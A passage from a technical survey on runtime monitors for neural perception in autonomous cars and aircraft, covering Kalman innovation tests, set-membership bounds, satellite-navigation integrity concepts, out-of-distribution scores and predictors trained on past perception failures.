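The monitor divides ν² by S, the variance the filter predicts for the innovation ν, and raises an alarm when the result is too large to be likely by chance. Suppose the vehicle ahead was 40 m away and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts 39 m but the camera measures 42 m, so ν is 3 m. If the expected standard deviation of ν is 1 m, ν²/S is 9. With normally distributed errors, ν²/S exceeds 6.6 for only about one in a hundred readings from a sound camera, so an alarm threshold of 6.6 would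 catch this jump.

The test is much weaker against persistent errors, because the filter gradually absorbs them into its estimate. A network that mistakes runway markings for the centre line, as in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, can do so in every image. Its successive estimates then agree with each other and with the aircraft's motion.

Set-membership estimation uses hard bounds instead of probabilities. The monitor keeps the set of all states that the past measurements allow, moves this set forward with the motion model, and intersects it with the states that the new measurement allows. If no state is left, at least one assumption was false.

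*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves what monitors of this kind guarantee. In the paper's example, an aircraft has to avoid another whose constant speed it can measure only to within Δ = 0.1. A monitor that compares only successive pairs of readings has to accept any change of up to 2Δ = 0.2, since one reading may be too low and the next too high. It would therefore accept the readings 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. A monitor that keeps a running set of the speeds consistent with every reading so far rejects them at the third reading.

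| Reading | Speeds this reading allows | Speeds all readings so far allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 | None |

Over n steps, pairwise checks can allow a total drift of up to 2Δ(n + 1), or 2.2 after ten steps in this example. The running set prevents this. It also usually shrinks as readings accumulate, so the controller can use a smaller safety margin.

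The controller has to choose a command that is safe for every state in the set, while the monitor only checks that at least one state in the set explains the measurements. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if both conditions hold, the system stays inside its invariant. They assumed that the sensors never exceed their error bound, so an alarm means that the physical model was wrong. To monitor a perception contract, a designer has to assume instead that the physical model is correct and treat an empty set as proof of a perception error.

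The empty set does not show which assumption failed. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) makes the same point about large differences between predictions and measurements. Such a difference is evidence of a mismatch, but a sensor fault, an outside disturbance and a model error can look alike. A gust of wind could therefore trigger an alarm about a working camera, unless the motion model allows for gusts.

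If the vehicle starts from a known position and tracks its own movement, its dynamics can also provide a trusted set that does not depend on the camera, but this set grows with time. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's heading is known to within 0.5 degrees and it moves at 5 m/s. The uncertainty in its sideways position then grows by about 4.4 cm every second and reaches 1.3 m after 30 seconds. This equals the contract's position bound, so from then on the monitor can no longer prove compliance.

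### Physical plausibility

Some rules need neither a second sensor nor a detailed motion model. Antonante and colleagues give several examples. An obstacle should not vanish while it is still in the field of view, and the car's estimated movement between two lidar scans should not exceed what the car can physically do. An object that the network labels a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 should still be labeled a cyclist, with a probability above 0.6, in the next five frames. Such rules take little computation to check, but they can miss a position error that builds up slowly to 2 m, because such an error may not break any of them.

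Known geometry allows a stricter test. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate points such as runway corners in a camera image and estimate the uncertainty of each location. Software then calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those points, works out where the points should appear from there, and compares these expected locations with the network's output. If the mismatch is large relative to the estimated uncertainties, the monitor rejects the image.

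The network's stated uncertainty would not be a safe test by itself. Valentin and colleagues warn that it is reliable only on the kind of data the network handles well, and that the network can be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. The shape of the runway does not depend on the network, but the uncertainties still set the scale of the comparison, so a network that overstates its uncertainty can make a large mismatch look acceptable.

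### The precedent in satellite navigation

The runway test adapts a method that aircraft already use with satellite navigation, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. Measurements from four satellites always fit some solution, even if one is wrong. With a fifth, the receiver can detect a disagreement. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and find the one whose removal restores agreement.

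Aviation has an exact vocabulary for what such a check has to achieve:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that is tolerable for the operation. It corresponds to the error bound in a perception contract.
- The protection level is an upper bound on the actual error that the system calculates during operation. It holds with a specified probability, even if there is a fault that the monitor has not detected.
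- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without an alarm.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted time between the error passing the alert limit and the alarm.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, carried this framework over to runway cameras. If r is the mismatch between the measurements and the best-fitting position, and τ is the alarm threshold, the integrity risk for an alert limit ℓ is

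P(|x̂ − x| > ℓ and r < τ)

The protection level is the smallest ℓ that keeps this probability within the permitted maximum. The crew may use the system if the protection level is below the alert limit. If it is above, the system counts as unavailable and the crew has to rely on other instruments.

Suppose the alert limit is 35 m. The system is usable with a protection level of 20 m but unavailable with one of 50 m, even if no measurement looks faulty and the actual error is only 3 m. In aviation, the system is therefore not used when the error cannot be shown to be within the alert limit. This protects against undetected errors but makes the system available less often, so designers try to make protection levels as tight as they can.

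Corner errors that fit the runway's geometry can go undetected. Four runway corners give eight pixel coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so the measurements can disagree in only two independent ways. If the corner errors look exactly like a sideways shift of the aircraft, the software finds a perfect fit at the wrong position. Bruvik and colleagues point out that without assumptions about which faults can occur, the protection level is infinite, because such a fault can move the estimate any distance without causing a mismatch.

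RAIM obtains a finite protection level by listing possible faults, such as one wrong measurement among sound ones, and giving each a probability. Part of the risk budget covers rare combinations of faults that the monitor does not check. This scheme works well for a clock fault on one satellite, but it is harder to apply to a perception network in fog, which can blur all four corners at once. Simultaneous errors are then no longer rare, and probabilities estimated in clear weather would be too low.

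### When one cause affects both sources

Fog can also undermine the camera and lidar check by corrupting both the trusted source and the monitored one. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 50 m away. In fog, the camera reads 40 m and the lidar, picking up reflections from water droplets, reads 41 m. T runs from 40.5 m to 41.5 m and lies inside C, so the monitor reports that compliance is proved, even though the camera's error is 10 m, four times what the contract allows. This common-cause failure is worse than no verdict because the monitor gives a definite but false answer.

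Common causes also make two sensors fail together more often than the usual calculation predicts, because it assumes that their failures are independent. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 readings, independent failures would coincide once in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from fog that affects both, they fail together at least once in 10,000 readings, a hundred times more often. Making either sensor more reliable in clear weather would not lower that minimum.

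The usual solution is to combine sensors that work in different ways. Radar uses much longer wavelengths than a camera or lidar, and fog affects it far less. In the simulated deer crossing, the radar detected an animal that both the camera and the lidar missed. The same approach applies to software. Antonante and colleagues note that two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label, in which case comparing them won't reveal the error. A detector based on simple geometry is less likely to share a learned network's mistakes.

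Diverse sensors still have common causes of failure, since they may share a power supply, a clock, a mounting bracket or a map. Spotorno and colleagues list sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools as places engineers must check for common causes, and stress that dividing a system into modules does not make the modules independent. The sensors must also cover the same area. When the deer left the radar's field of view, the radar's resistance to the fault no longer helped.

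A diverse sensor may also be less precise in the quantity being checked. Automotive radar, for example, measures distance well but direction poorly. At 40 m, a 1-degree error in direction puts an object 0.7 m off to the side, which could be too large an error for checking a tight bound on lane position.

Testing can find some of the causes that make sensors fail together, but it cannot easily show that joint failures are rare. To conclude with 95% confidence that two sensors fail together less than once in a million readings, engineers would need about three million independent readings without a joint failure. Successive frames from one drive are not independent, because they share the same weather and road.

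Another option is to make the trusted source's tolerance depend on the conditions. If the monitor widened the lidar's tolerance from 0.5 m to 15 m in fog, T would run from 26 m to 56 m. T would then include the true distance of 50 m, and the monitor would return no verdict instead of a false proof of compliance. Engineers would need to know how far the lidar can err in fog, and the vehicle would need to detect fog without relying on the sensors that fog degrades.

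## Out-of-distribution scores as evidence of perception error

A car can check its camera against a working lidar, but an aircraft with a single camera, or a car whose lidar and camera are both in fog, may have no reliable second source. The monitor then has only the image and the activity inside the perception network. From one or both, it can compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how much the input differs from the training data, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

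A network may produce a correct estimate from an unusual image, so a designer who relies on the out-of-distribution score needs an argument that an unfamiliar input leads to a wrong estimate.

### Five common scores

Most OOD scores come from research on image classifiers. A classifier gives each class k a number g_k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_j exp(g_j)

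The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. When it is low, the network is undecided between classes, and the monitor treats the input as unfamiliar. The energy score uses the logits directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), which lists about twenty scores, gives it as

E = −T log Σ_k exp(g_k / T)

where T is a constant, often 1. High energy means that all the logits are small. Suppose one image produces the logits 5, 2 and 1, and another produces 1, −2 and −3. The differences between the logits are the same, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.94 for both images. The energy is −5.1 for the first and −1.1 for the second, which therefore counts as less familiar. The network found little evidence for any class in it.

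The Mahalanobis distance works on features, the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer passes to its output layer. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how much the features normally vary. For a new image with features φ, the distance is

D = min_c (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

The matrix scales each deviation by how much that feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance if it occurs in the first feature and 25 if it occurs in the second.

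Nearest-neighbour scores use the same features but don't assume that they are normally distributed. The monitor stores the features of the training images and measures how far the new image's features are from those of the closest training image, or the tenth closest, for example.

An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the image and its reconstruction. *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025), which applied the method to data from metro trains in Porto, states the underlying assumption that normal data have a much smaller reconstruction error than failures. Fog could break this assumption because an image with little detail may be easy to rebuild.

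Only classifiers have logits, and the taxiing aircraft's network outputs a distance and an angle instead of a class. Its monitor would have to use one of the other three scores. If it used the Mahalanobis distance, it would measure it from the training images as a whole instead of from each class. Object detectors have class scores, but only for the objects they detect. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), on driving, notes that a detector may miss an unfamiliar object or confidently label it as something it knows. If the detector misses the object, it draws no box around it, so a score computed for each box doesn't cover that object.

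Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score that separates the two kinds of input perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### From an unfamiliar image to a wrong estimate

The argument for using such a score as a violation alarm has three premises:

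1. The score is high on unfamiliar inputs and low on familiar ones.
2. On unfamiliar inputs, the perception error leaves the error bound.
3. On familiar inputs, the perception error stays inside it.

The monitor raises false alarms if the network is accurate on unfamiliar images. It misses violations if the network makes errors on familiar images, or if unfamiliar images get low out-of-distribution scores. Researchers have tested whether each of these three conditions occurs, mostly on image classifiers and more recently on driving and flight data.

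### Unfamiliar images with low scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that nothing in a classifier's training requires it to learn what separates its own classes from everything else. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog, so the network represented dogs much like cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting the dogs as out-of-distribution.

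To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This is not possible for a real monitor, because its designers don't know in advance which unfamiliar images it will receive. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder test sets. With features from the largest network tested, which had been pre-trained on internet images, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 short of perfect, a gap that no score computed from those features can close.

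Scores based on logits have a different weakness, since they measure how clearly the network scores one class above the others. A photograph of a desk and a chair can produce similar scores for both classes, even if the network was trained on pictures like it. A picture of something new can still fit one class very well. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

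Estimating how probable each input is under the training distribution can fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, even though it looks like a more direct solution. For example, suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar values assigns −2 and 2 the same probability density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The best detector flags the larger values, without needing an accurate model of the familiar ones. Detection on ImageNet features also improved as researchers made their model of the familiar data worse.

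Most of these tests used new kinds of object, whereas rain on a runway changes only the appearance of a familiar one. Li and colleagues see a conflict between detecting such changes and making a network's output insensitive to brightness, noise and position, as engineers try to do. The less the output varies with brightness or noise, the less useful it is for detecting a change in them. One popular remedy is to train the network to be uncertain on a set of strange images. This improved detection on most of their tests with new objects, but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.

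Published AUROC figures also depend on how the test set was built. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class that the network had trained on. Correcting this raised an AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

There are theoretical limits on how far a better score could fix these failures. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that sees only familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. They call the task learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector available to it. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

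If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar image distributions is allowed, out-of-distribution detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. When the same image could come from either, the right decision depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which cannot be learned from the training data. Fang and colleagues also proved that removing the overlap is not enough in general. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, the task is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that it offers little practical help.

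Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for assumptions that make the task possible. They found that assuming no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough, even if any detector is allowed and the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. It is enough to assume a gap, meaning that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every input the familiar distribution can produce. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so the monitor can accept those inputs and reject the rest by using a nearest-neighbour score with threshold τ. This monitor never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data cover more of the familiar region.

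Such a gap may well separate a photograph of a frog from photographs of road signs, but it does not separate foggy scenes from clear ones, because fog thickens gradually. The theorem therefore helps least with the weather changes that matter most to a vehicle.

The impossibility results concern detectors that are trained only on familiar data but must handle a very wide range of unfamiliar data. They don't rule out a monitor that works for rain, darkness and a dirty lens on one particular aircraft, and engineers can test whether a monitor does. They also don't apply to a monitor that has learned from examples of failure. Fang and colleagues give conditions under which detection is learnable, and conclude that different situations need different algorithms. The theorems are also about recognising unfamiliar inputs, whereas a monitor for a perception contract has to recognise large errors,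 which may be easier or harder.

### Correct estimates on unfamiliar images

The premise that a network fails on unfamiliar inputs is true by definition when the input belongs to a class the network doesn't have. A network that knows only cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly. When only the appearance changes, accuracy usually declines by degrees, as in the full brightness series from Guérin and colleagues:

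| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.379 |

Nothing in this series marks the point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution. If that point is set at factor 2, a perfect OOD detector rejects images even though the network reads four-fifths of them correctly. If it is set at factor 4, the detector accepts the images at factor 3, almost half of which the network misreads.

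A perception contract sets a limit on perception error, but the same image brightness may cause one network to exceed that limit and not another. When the limit varies with the state, it also depends on where the vehicle is, which an image score alone does not reflect.

Studies of networks that output numbers instead of classes have found that the premise that out-of-distribution inputs bring larger errors often fails. *MOOD* (2026) tested networks that predict material properties in 264 settings designed to be out-of-distribution, and the average error rose in only 153. *CURE-OOD* (2026), on predicting how long patients survive, compared how much each change in the data harmed the predictions with how easily the change could be detected. For one of the three methods examined, the rank correlation across 16 cases was 0.050, or almost none. Both tasks differ greatly from runway perception,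 but their outputs are closer to a position estimate than class labels are.

Dario and colleagues' tests of a runway detection network show that how well an OOD alarm indicates a perception error depends heavily on the type of disturbance. Their OOD monitor rejected every image with strong artificial noise, and the network misread most of those. The monitor also rejected every image with a medium amount of ordinary blur, although the network read 58% of them correctly. With a medium amount of frosted-glass blur, the network misread 39% of all images but only 31% of the rejected ones, so an alarm in that test was slight evidence that the network was right.

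### Wrong estimates on familiar images

Several earlier papers, among them *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), had tested monitors both on misread familiar images and on unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues asked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs can stand in for detecting errors. They took three collections of small images as familiar data: two of everyday objects and one of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets, which made 27 in total:

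- three sets of images from classes the network did not have
- three sets of altered test images, which were brighter, blurred or pixelated
- three sets of adversarial images, with small changes calculated to make the network fail

With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors it caught. Its median recall on the new classes was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those scenarios. Recall was lower still on the altered and adversarial images.

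These misses were all familiar images that the network misread, so better OOD detection could not have caught them. The figure also depends heavily on the share of images that come from new classes. Suppose a network misreads 6.3% of familiar images, as in the brightness series, and all images from new classes. With equal numbers of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/1.063, or 94%, of the errors. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, which may be more realistic for a vehicle in ordinary service, the same detector catches 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

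Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the maximum softmax probability, energy, a variant of each that clips extreme values inside the network, the Mahalanobis distance, and Outside-the-Box, which stores ranges of feature values much as the runway detector's OMS monitor did. The ranking changed with the task, and Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of network errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who relied on published OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

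A monitor meant to detect perception errors can be improved slightly by leaving out the training images that the network misread. One of the networks misread 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 learns to accept inputs like those 127. Leaving misread images out raised the average recall of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77 across the 54 scenarios, with almost no loss of precision, and it adds no computation at runtime.

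In the same month, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) made much the same criticism, that researchers claimed to be detecting failures while testing for a label unrelated to the classifier. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the gap with a detector for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was designed for, and a rare European sign may appear in too few training images. But the network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, for example because of the training settings its engineers chose, and an image of that sign can look entirely familiar.

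Some evidence supports using out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to detect perception error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested how well scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Every score did much better when the network had read the familiar images correctly than when it had misread them. Misread familiar images therefore tend to get scores like those of unfamiliar images. An OOD test counts alarms on these images as false, but they would be correct alarms for a monitor of a perception contract.

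### Tests on driving data

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) comes closest so far to testing a perception contract. It studies LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from a car's seven cameras. It counts an image set as a failure if the matched lanes are on average more than 0.5 m from their true positions. This criterion works like a fixed error bound, although it ignores lanes that the network missed or falsely detected.

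Their OOD score was similar to the Mahalanobis distance but more flexible. They reduced the network's internal features to 128 dimensions and modeled the training data as a mixture of 32 to 64 Gaussians. An input scored high if it was improbable under this mixture. On 4,439 test frames, the AUROC for detecting failures was between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on which features they used. Even with the best features, a frame with a small error scored higher than a frame with a large error in about 27% of such pairs.

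The researchers set the alarm threshold using measured errors from separate recordings. With this threshold, the best score flagged 16% of the frames. The flagged frames had an average error of 0.66 m, compared with 0.47 m for the accepted frames, but rejecting them lowered the average error by only 5.6%. The result did not depend much on the 0.5 m limit, since the AUROC stayed between 0.65 and 0.74 for limits from 0.3 m to 0.75 m.

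The same kind of score failed on a second network, VAD, which plans the car's path directly from camera images. A path counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path, or if it caused a collision the human had avoided. The AUROC was 0.50 with features from the front cameras and 0.53 with features from the network's overhead view of the scene. A monitor trained on recorded failures reached 0.90 using only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path, so the failures could be predicted from other information. The scores may have failed because many of the errors concerned speed and timing, which may have little to do with how unusual the scene looks.

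Advani and colleagues tested only two networks, on recorded drives in which the network's output did not steer the car. Their results are consistent with the earlier design in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* by Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023). They used one module to detect new situations and another to estimate the error in predicting how other road users will move, because they reasoned that a familiar situation can also be hard to predict. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) judged their monitor only by whether it detected plans that led to a collision. They took this criterion from Ferreira and colleagues, who had argued that monitors should be tested on incorrect predictions.

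### What a weak score can still guarantee

An out-of-distribution score can be useful even though the evidence counts against reading a high score as "the estimate is wrong". Suppose engineers have recordings in which the true state is known, so they can mark every frame where the error exceeded the bound. They can then set the threshold low enough to catch, say, 95% of those frames. If the vehicle later operates under the same mix of conditions, the monitor should catch about 95% of new violations too, and statistical methods can turn this into a guarantee. This works even if the score doesn't measure unfamiliarity correctly. Sinha and colleagues used this approach to set the taxiing aircraft's threshold from 100 recorded runs.

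Guaranteeing that a weak score catches most bad frames means accepting many false alarms. If the scores of good and bad frames follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROC determines what fraction of good frames will trigger an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the bad ones.

| AUROC for detecting violations | Good frames that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.73 | 78% |
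| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

The unfamiliarity score's best AUROC on LaneSegNet was 0.73, at which the car would have to reject more than three-quarters of its good frames. The guarantee would be valid, but the car could hardly drive. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in a benchmark, rejects one good frame in twenty, or one every two seconds at ten frames a second. A designer could reduce false alarms by accepting fewer detections or by requiring several high scores in a row.

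The guarantee also covers only the conditions in the recordings. If they contain rain but no snow, the 95% applies to rain, and snow may produce large errors with low scores. This is a problem because an OOD score is meant to handle conditions that nobody recorded. Engineers can add artificial fog, noise and blur to their recordings, but the runway detector results suggest that a threshold that suits one disturbance may be useless for another.

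In a second defence, Hodge and colleagues treat an OOD alarm as a sign that the system has left the conditions its safety case covers. If engineers tested a network on clear mornings, the conformance rate they measured no longer applies once the images look different, even if the next estimate is accurate. On this view, the aircraft is right to stop in heavy fog, although its network would have read most of the images correctly.

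A high out-of-distribution score is a sound reason to slow down or hand over control, provided the score rises in unfamiliar conditions. It does not detect errors on familiar images, such as when the network mistakes painted markings for the centre line. To catch those, a monitor needs information about where this particular network goes wrong, which unlabelled training images do not contain.

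## Predictors trained on a perception system's past failures

A network that mistakes other painted runway markings for the centre line will probably make the same mistake again. If engineers record enough such mistakes, they can train a second model, the predictor, to recognise the inputs that cause them. Roboticists call this approach introspective perception. The predictor receives either the perception network's sensor data or the network's internal activity, and estimates whether the network's output is wrong.

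Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, give the idea a general form. If F is the perception function and z the sensor data, the error follows a distribution φ that depends on z:

e = x − F(z), where e ~ φ(z)

The predictor learns to approximate φ from recorded pairs of sensor data and errors. Each perception network has its own φ, so two networks can have different predicted errors on the same image. An OOD score computed from the image alone would be the same for both.

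### Where the failure labels come from

To label a recording, engineers need to know the true state, at least approximately. Annotating images by hand is slow, so Rabiee and Biswas describe two ways for a robot to produce the labels itself.

One way to find a perception system's past failures is to compare its output with that of a better sensor. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, because the others can use the predictor once it is trained. Engineers can also compare the output with the results of a program that is too slow to use while driving, such as a detailed 3D reconstruction, which they run on the recordings afterwards.

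The other way to label errors is to compare estimates over time. A robot that has driven past a post has seen it from many angles, so it can now estimate more accurately how far away the post was ten seconds ago. If its estimate at the time was 5 m and its later estimate is 6 m, the label is an error of 1 m.

Under a perception contract, the natural label is whether the error e was outside the bound ε(x). This is easy to calculate from recordings where the true state x is known, even when the bound varies with the state. A predictor that outputs only the size of the error is less convenient, because the vehicle would need to know x during operation to look up the bound.

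### Early work on drones and ground robots

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, flew a small drone through a forest using a single forward camera. The perception system built a depth map, which the planner used to choose among 78 paths, each 5 m long. For the training data, a stereo camera provided a second depth map. The label for each image was the fraction of paths that the single-camera map correctly classified as clear or blocked, so a depth error counted only if it changed a path's classification.

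Daftry and colleagues trained the predictor on 50,000 images. It used the current image and the apparent motion between recent frames to compute a failure score from 0 to 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its planner and moved sideways or vertically for 3 seconds, without rotating. They chose these movements because fast rotation and bad exposure were known causes of failure, and a new viewpoint might remove them. At 1.5 m/s, the drone flew about 1,000 m on average before its pilot had to intervene, much farther than without the predictor.

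They also compared the predictor with the depth estimator's own measure of uncertainty, and the predictor was better at picking out the images with large errors. For the least accurate of three depth estimators, that measure did little better than chance.

A score for the whole image does not show where the problem is. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) divided each image from a wheeled robot into overlapping patches and predicted one of four outcomes for each: an obstacle correctly detected, an obstacle missed, free ground correctly recognised, or an obstacle reported where there was none. A Kinect depth camera supplied the labels. The predictor learned, for example, that the robot's stereo vision would report reflections in puddles as obstacles.

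They then trained a separate predictor for a different stereo program. In one corridor, both programs mistook a reflection on the floor for a hole, but only one failed to detect a blank wall. The predictors correctly predicted where each program would fail, which an OOD score based on the image could not have done.

### Using predictions without an alarm

A prediction can improve the estimate itself instead of triggering a fallback. Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, applied this to visual localisation, in which a robot tracks distinctive points from image to image and calculates its own position from them. Points on a moving shadow or a shiny floor are misleading. Their predictor gives every pixel a cost c from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a point there is likely to have a large error. The robot then selects fewer points from costly regions and limits the influence of those it keeps through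 the parameter

δ = δ_max (1 − c)/(1 + c)

A point whose squared error exceeds δ counts for less in the calculation. A cost of 0.5 lowers δ to a third of its maximum, and a cost of 1 lowers it to zero.

In 7 km of driving around a campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 m to 621 m. On KITTI, a public driving dataset with few difficult scenes, the average position error stayed the same. The later paper by Rabiee and Biswas describes a drawback in simulated high-speed turns. The robot rejected unreliable points on the asphalt but could not find enough replacements, so it lost track more often than with the original system, which kept the unreliable points.

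A planner can also use predictions to avoid places where perception is likely to fail. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) chose routes by combining these predictions with the robot's experience during operation. Navigation failures were over 80% less frequent than with earlier planners that learned only from the locations of past failures.

### Predicting that a detector has missed someone

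Some predictors look for pedestrians that an object detector has missed and that therefore have no box to score. Rabiee and Biswas describe an early approach from 2018, in which Ramanagopal and colleagues used disagreements between detections in the left and right images of a stereo camera as signs of a missed object.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, instead used human annotations to identify failures. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on photographs from the public COCO collection and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone. A detection counted only if its box sufficiently overlapped the annotated one.

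The predictor combines the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from images without labels. One part of the predictor converts the detector's activity into a list of 64 numbers, a, and another converts DINO's output into a list b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

Training pushes the score towards 1 for safe images and towards −1 for unsafe ones. The system rejects an image if its score is below a threshold. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the predictor would reject 5% of safe images, then measured the percentage of people in the remaining images that YOLOv8 had found.

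| Monitor | COCO test images | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six new image types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour OOD score | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Predictor using DINO only | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Predictor using DINO and the detector | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On the COCO images, the full predictor reduced the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%. The OOD scores barely separated safe from unsafe images there, since most of the misses occurred in ordinary photographs. Their AUROC was at most 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the predictor.

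The OOD scores were fitted only to safe images, so part of this advantage comes from the failure labels. The DINO-only predictor had the same labels but reached only 69.1%, which suggests that the detector's internal activity contains much of the useful information. The angle itself mattered less, since the result was still 83.7% when Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier and kept both sources.

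The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for these images, but its results show an average of 34.2%, only 1.4 points above the nearest-neighbour score. On sketches, the nearest-neighbour score did better. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the original thresholds for the new images, so the monitors may have rejected different shares of them, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

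The label is also coarse, because an image is labelled unsafe whether the detector misses one distant figure in a crowd or the only person present. Running DINO alongside the detector adds considerable computing time, and Zimmermann and colleagues left measuring the delay to future work.

### Finding the images that lead an aircraft off the runway

Recorded failures are scarce when a vehicle rarely fails, and dangerous to collect. Gupta and colleagues generated theirs in a flight simulator, using a method from Chakraborty and Bansal's earlier *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022). Reachability analysis works out which starting states lead to failure. Let l(x) be the distance to the runway edge, negative once the aircraft is off the runway. The value of a starting state is the smallest l along the path that the aircraft then follows:

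V(x) = min l(x(t)) for t from 0 to 8 seconds

If V(x) is zero or less, the aircraft reaches the edge within 8 seconds.

The researchers divided position and heading into a grid of about a million states. For each state, the simulator rendered the camera image, the network estimated the position, and the controller calculated a steering command. These commands let the researchers work backwards from the runway edge to find all the states that lead there, without simulating each path separately. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) estimated that simulating a million separate runs would take about 70 days, whereas their newer version of the analysis took about 15 hours.

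Gupta and colleagues trained a standard image classifier to predict failures on three runways, at two times of day and with two levels of cloud. They sampled 20,000 images from each of the 12 combinations and labelled an image unsafe if the state it showed led the aircraft off the runway. The classifier learned to predict this label from the image alone. They tested it at a new time of day, on the same three runways and two others. It recognised 90% to 97% of the unsafe images, depending on the runway and cloud.

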